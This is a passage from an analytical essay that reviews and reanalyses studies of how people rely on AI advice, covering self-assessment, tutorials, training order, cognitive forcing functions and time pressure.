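In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who overrate their own performance rely less on AI. Their 249 participants answered four-option logic questions alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. After six questions, four of which the AI had got right, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

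| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 4 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The last two rows follow from the first two, and they are ranges because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation can still choose another wrong option. As He and colleagues conclude, people who overestimated their score rejected more right recommendations than the other groups did. But they also accepted at least 0.8 of the two wrong recommendations on average, so they were not simply ignoring the AI. Many may have been unable to tell good advice from bad.

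The experiment also cannot show that overconfidence caused the rejections, because rejecting good advice can lower a participant's score and make an otherwise accurate self-assessment too high. Suppose two participants each believe they got four questions right. The first accepts every recommendation and does get four right. The second rejects one correct recommendation and gets three. They are equally confident, but only the second counts as overestimating her score. Asking participants how sure they were of each first answer before showing them the advice would avoid this problem.

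About half the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the phrases that had most influenced the model. These had no significant effect on accuracy, reliance or self-assessment, and only 28 percent of those who saw them rated them positively.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

After the first six questions, everyone answered four more, and half the participants received a tutorial alongside these four questions. It showed them the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also revealed the AI's mistakes. Everyone then answered another six questions.

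Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and received the tutorial, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions (p < 0.001). The effects on performance were mixed.

| | Underestimated their first score | Overestimated their first score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | From 73% to 55% | From 46% to 51% |
| Right advice accepted after a wrong first answer | From 68% to 45% | From 24% to 36% |
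| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | From 72% to 30% | From 29% to 52% |

On these figures, the tutorial reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections among people who had overrated themselves, and increased both among people who had underrated themselves. Only the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. He and colleagues suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought, or who saw the AI fail, came to think they were better than the AI.

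Much of this pattern could have arisen without a tutorial. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often been lucky and will tend to score lower next time, while those who overestimate it have often been unlucky and will tend to score higher. After the tutorial, the two groups scored 55 and 51 percent, compared with an average of 57 percent over all participants and both sets of questions. The error in self-assessment should also shrink, because the researchers selected people who had just misjudged themselves.

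Comparing everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. On the last six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.122) or agreement with the AI (p = 0.054). He et al. suggest that benefits for some people cancelled out harm to others, but the tutorial may have had little effect on anyone. It had little downside, since neither total time nor trust in the AI changed significantly.

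### Judging one's own work with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked people to estimate their scores on twenty questions from a law-school admission test. In the second of two studies, one group had to consult ChatGPT on every question and the other worked alone.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
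|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |

People who used ChatGPT and people who worked unaided both overestimated their scores by almost four questions. A 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.9 questions less overestimation with ChatGPT to 0.7 more. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 people from the unaided group, mostly for finishing too quickly, and only five from the ChatGPT group. But it does not support the researchers' conclusion that AI use leads people to overestimate their performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites work in which AI tools reduced people's overconfidence, though they sometimes made self-assessment less precise.

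The first study, in which all 246 participants used ChatGPT, suggests where the overestimates came from. Participants scored 12.98 on average but thought they had scored 16.50. They thought they would have scored 11.61 without ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.74, when it actually averaged 13.65. They seem to have had too much confidence in the system rather than to have mistaken its competence for their own, which should have put their estimated unaided score much closer to their aided one. If ChatGPT had been able to answer about 18 questions, as they believed, their estimate of their own score might have been about right.

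Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. If we randomly pick one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, there is about a 62 percent chance that the participant was more confident in the right one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the chance would be 50 percent. Such ratings would help little in deciding which answers to check again.

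In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised participants extra money for estimating their own scores accurately, but participants overestimated them about as much as in the first study. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Fernandes suggests that an AI could ask users to explain their reasoning. The study did not test this, but in the loan study, people on a video call rated their own understanding lower after writing down how the model worked.

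Aalto University also reports that most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. But participants in the first study sent 11,944 messages for 4,920 questions, an average of 2.4 per question, so at least some of them sent a good deal more than one.

### The video researchers' advice

Nourani and colleagues propose several ways to prevent the effects of a misleading first impression. The kitchen-policy experiment tested none of them, so their effects on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are unknown.

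The first is guided training before people use a system for real decisions. The designer chooses outputs she knows are right or wrong, starts mostly with the system's strengths, and includes an occasional error. She explains why each error happened, using a different format from the explanations for correct outputs. For example, a kitchen-policy user might see the system find carrots several times, then label a mango as a pineapple, with a note that it often confuses the two.

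Showing users the system's strengths first makes sense if it gives them a better mental model, but the evidence for that is weak, because users who saw the strengths first may only have had a higher opinion of the system. An occasional error may also do little to make people careful. In the face experiment, only the people who saw most of the errors early became more cautious. But nobody explained the errors, and an explained error might teach people more.

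Training can also mislead people about how often the system fails. Suppose four of ten training examples are errors, but the system is right 95 percent of the time in use. A user who keeps count will put its accuracy at 60 percent after training and at only 83 percent after another twenty outputs, nineteen of them right. Designers would have to tell users that errors are more common in training than in real use. People relied on the AI less after the debugging exercise by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, which shows that practice with a system's weaknesses can reduce reliance more generally.

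Nourani and colleagues also propose giving users a general explanation of the system before explaining individual outputs. For the cooking system, this could be a table of error rates for each food, like the one in the developers' interface. Users would learn from it that the system is better with carrots than with pineapples, rather than having to discover this themselves.

*Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested the effect of telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. People who received this information with the AI's decisions followed its correct decisions significantly more often, but the change for wrong decisions was not significant. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between groups.

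The last proposal is that designers should show more errors early in training if their priority is to limit users' mistakes, and begin with strengths if they can tolerate more mistakes for the sake of a better mental model. This advice treats all mistakes alike, but their consequences can differ greatly. Someone who wrongly accepts a fire detector's "no fire" may let a building burn, while someone who wrongly rejects it wastes a few minutes. With an alarm that is usually right, wrongly rejecting it is the dangerous mistake. A designer would therefore need to know how the order of training affects each kind of mistake, but the kitchen-policy papers report only total errors.

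### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them. In one, users saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it. In another, they made their own decision first and could then revise it. In the third, they had to wait for the advice. According to He and colleagues, these functions reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

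Each method has a drawback, which is most serious for videos when the user must decide before she gets any help. In the query-review experiment, explanations nearly halved the time people needed, but people would lose most of that benefit if they had to search the whole video before seeing a highlight. A designer could show the highlighted segments from the start and withhold only the system's answer, so the user would know where to look but still have to judge what she saw.

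Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation could also increase wrong rejections if people become attached to their first answer. All the participants in *Knowing About Knowing* decided first. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 45 percent of the time. In the end, 57 percent of their answers were right, whereas accepting every recommendation would have made 67 percent right. The study had no group that saw the recommendations immediately, so it is unclear how much of this underreliance came from deciding first.

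### More time for doubtful answers

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow wrong advice less when they have more time. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) gives a critical account of their two experiments. In both, online workers used facts about students, such as their parents' education, to predict who would pass a class, with advice from an AI. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose fifteen training cases to match that accuracy.

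In the first experiment, the workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each of 36 cases. The researchers reversed eight of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 percent. Workers with 25 seconds rejected the reversed predictions more often than those with less time. But the result was barely significant, and the researchers did not report overall accuracy, so the extra time may also have led them to reject more of the correct predictions.

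In the second experiment, the researchers trained the AI without three useful facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied. Its accuracy in the main task was about 60 percent. Some workers had 18 seconds for every case. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, which gave them more time on the cases where the AI was more likely to be wrong. One group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and another worked without AI.

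Collins finds the same trade-off across all the conditions in the published graphs. Where people accepted fewer wrong predictions, they also accepted fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was much the same, so targeted time brought no clear improvement.

The value of such a trade depends on the system's accuracy. Suppose a remedy lowers the share of wrong outputs that people accept by x points and the share of right outputs that they accept by y points. On a question with two answers, it improves overall accuracy only if

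(1 − p) × x > p × y

For the remedy to help, x must be more than 1.5 times y at 60 percent accuracy and more than 5.7 times y at 85 percent. Giving people time only for doubtful cases makes sense in principle because p is lower for those cases. If the AI is right about half of them, the remedy helps whenever x is larger than y. Choosing cases this way works only if the AI's confidence is reliably lower when it is wrong.

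### When following advice is not a bias

Rastogi and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to anchoring bias, with the AI's prediction as the anchor. They point out that when the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone. Collins objects that this would happen to anyone who gave the AI's advice any weight. The workers could have avoided it only by ignoring the AI completely, but then they would have lost its help when it was right. In those cases, people with the AI did much better than people alone.

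The workers also had good reason to trust the AI. A worker who is right 60 percent of the time and believes the AI is right 85 percent of the time should expect it to be right in 79 percent of their disagreements, by the formula at the start of this section. If the AI's true accuracy is 60 percent, it is right in only 50 percent of them. She then gains nothing by following it, but her mistake comes from what the researchers told her.

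Collins argues that people more often give good advice too little weight. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Users in the second ChatGPT study also scored slightly below ChatGPT (p = 0.031).

His objection applies to a video recogniser when users cannot check its output, as with most of the kitchen-policy videos. It applies much less once a user has watched the segment. If she then recognises an onion 95 percent of the time and the system is right 80 percent of the time, the system will be right in only about 17 percent of their disagreements. She would therefore be mistaken to accept its answer over what she has just seen, even though the system is usually right.
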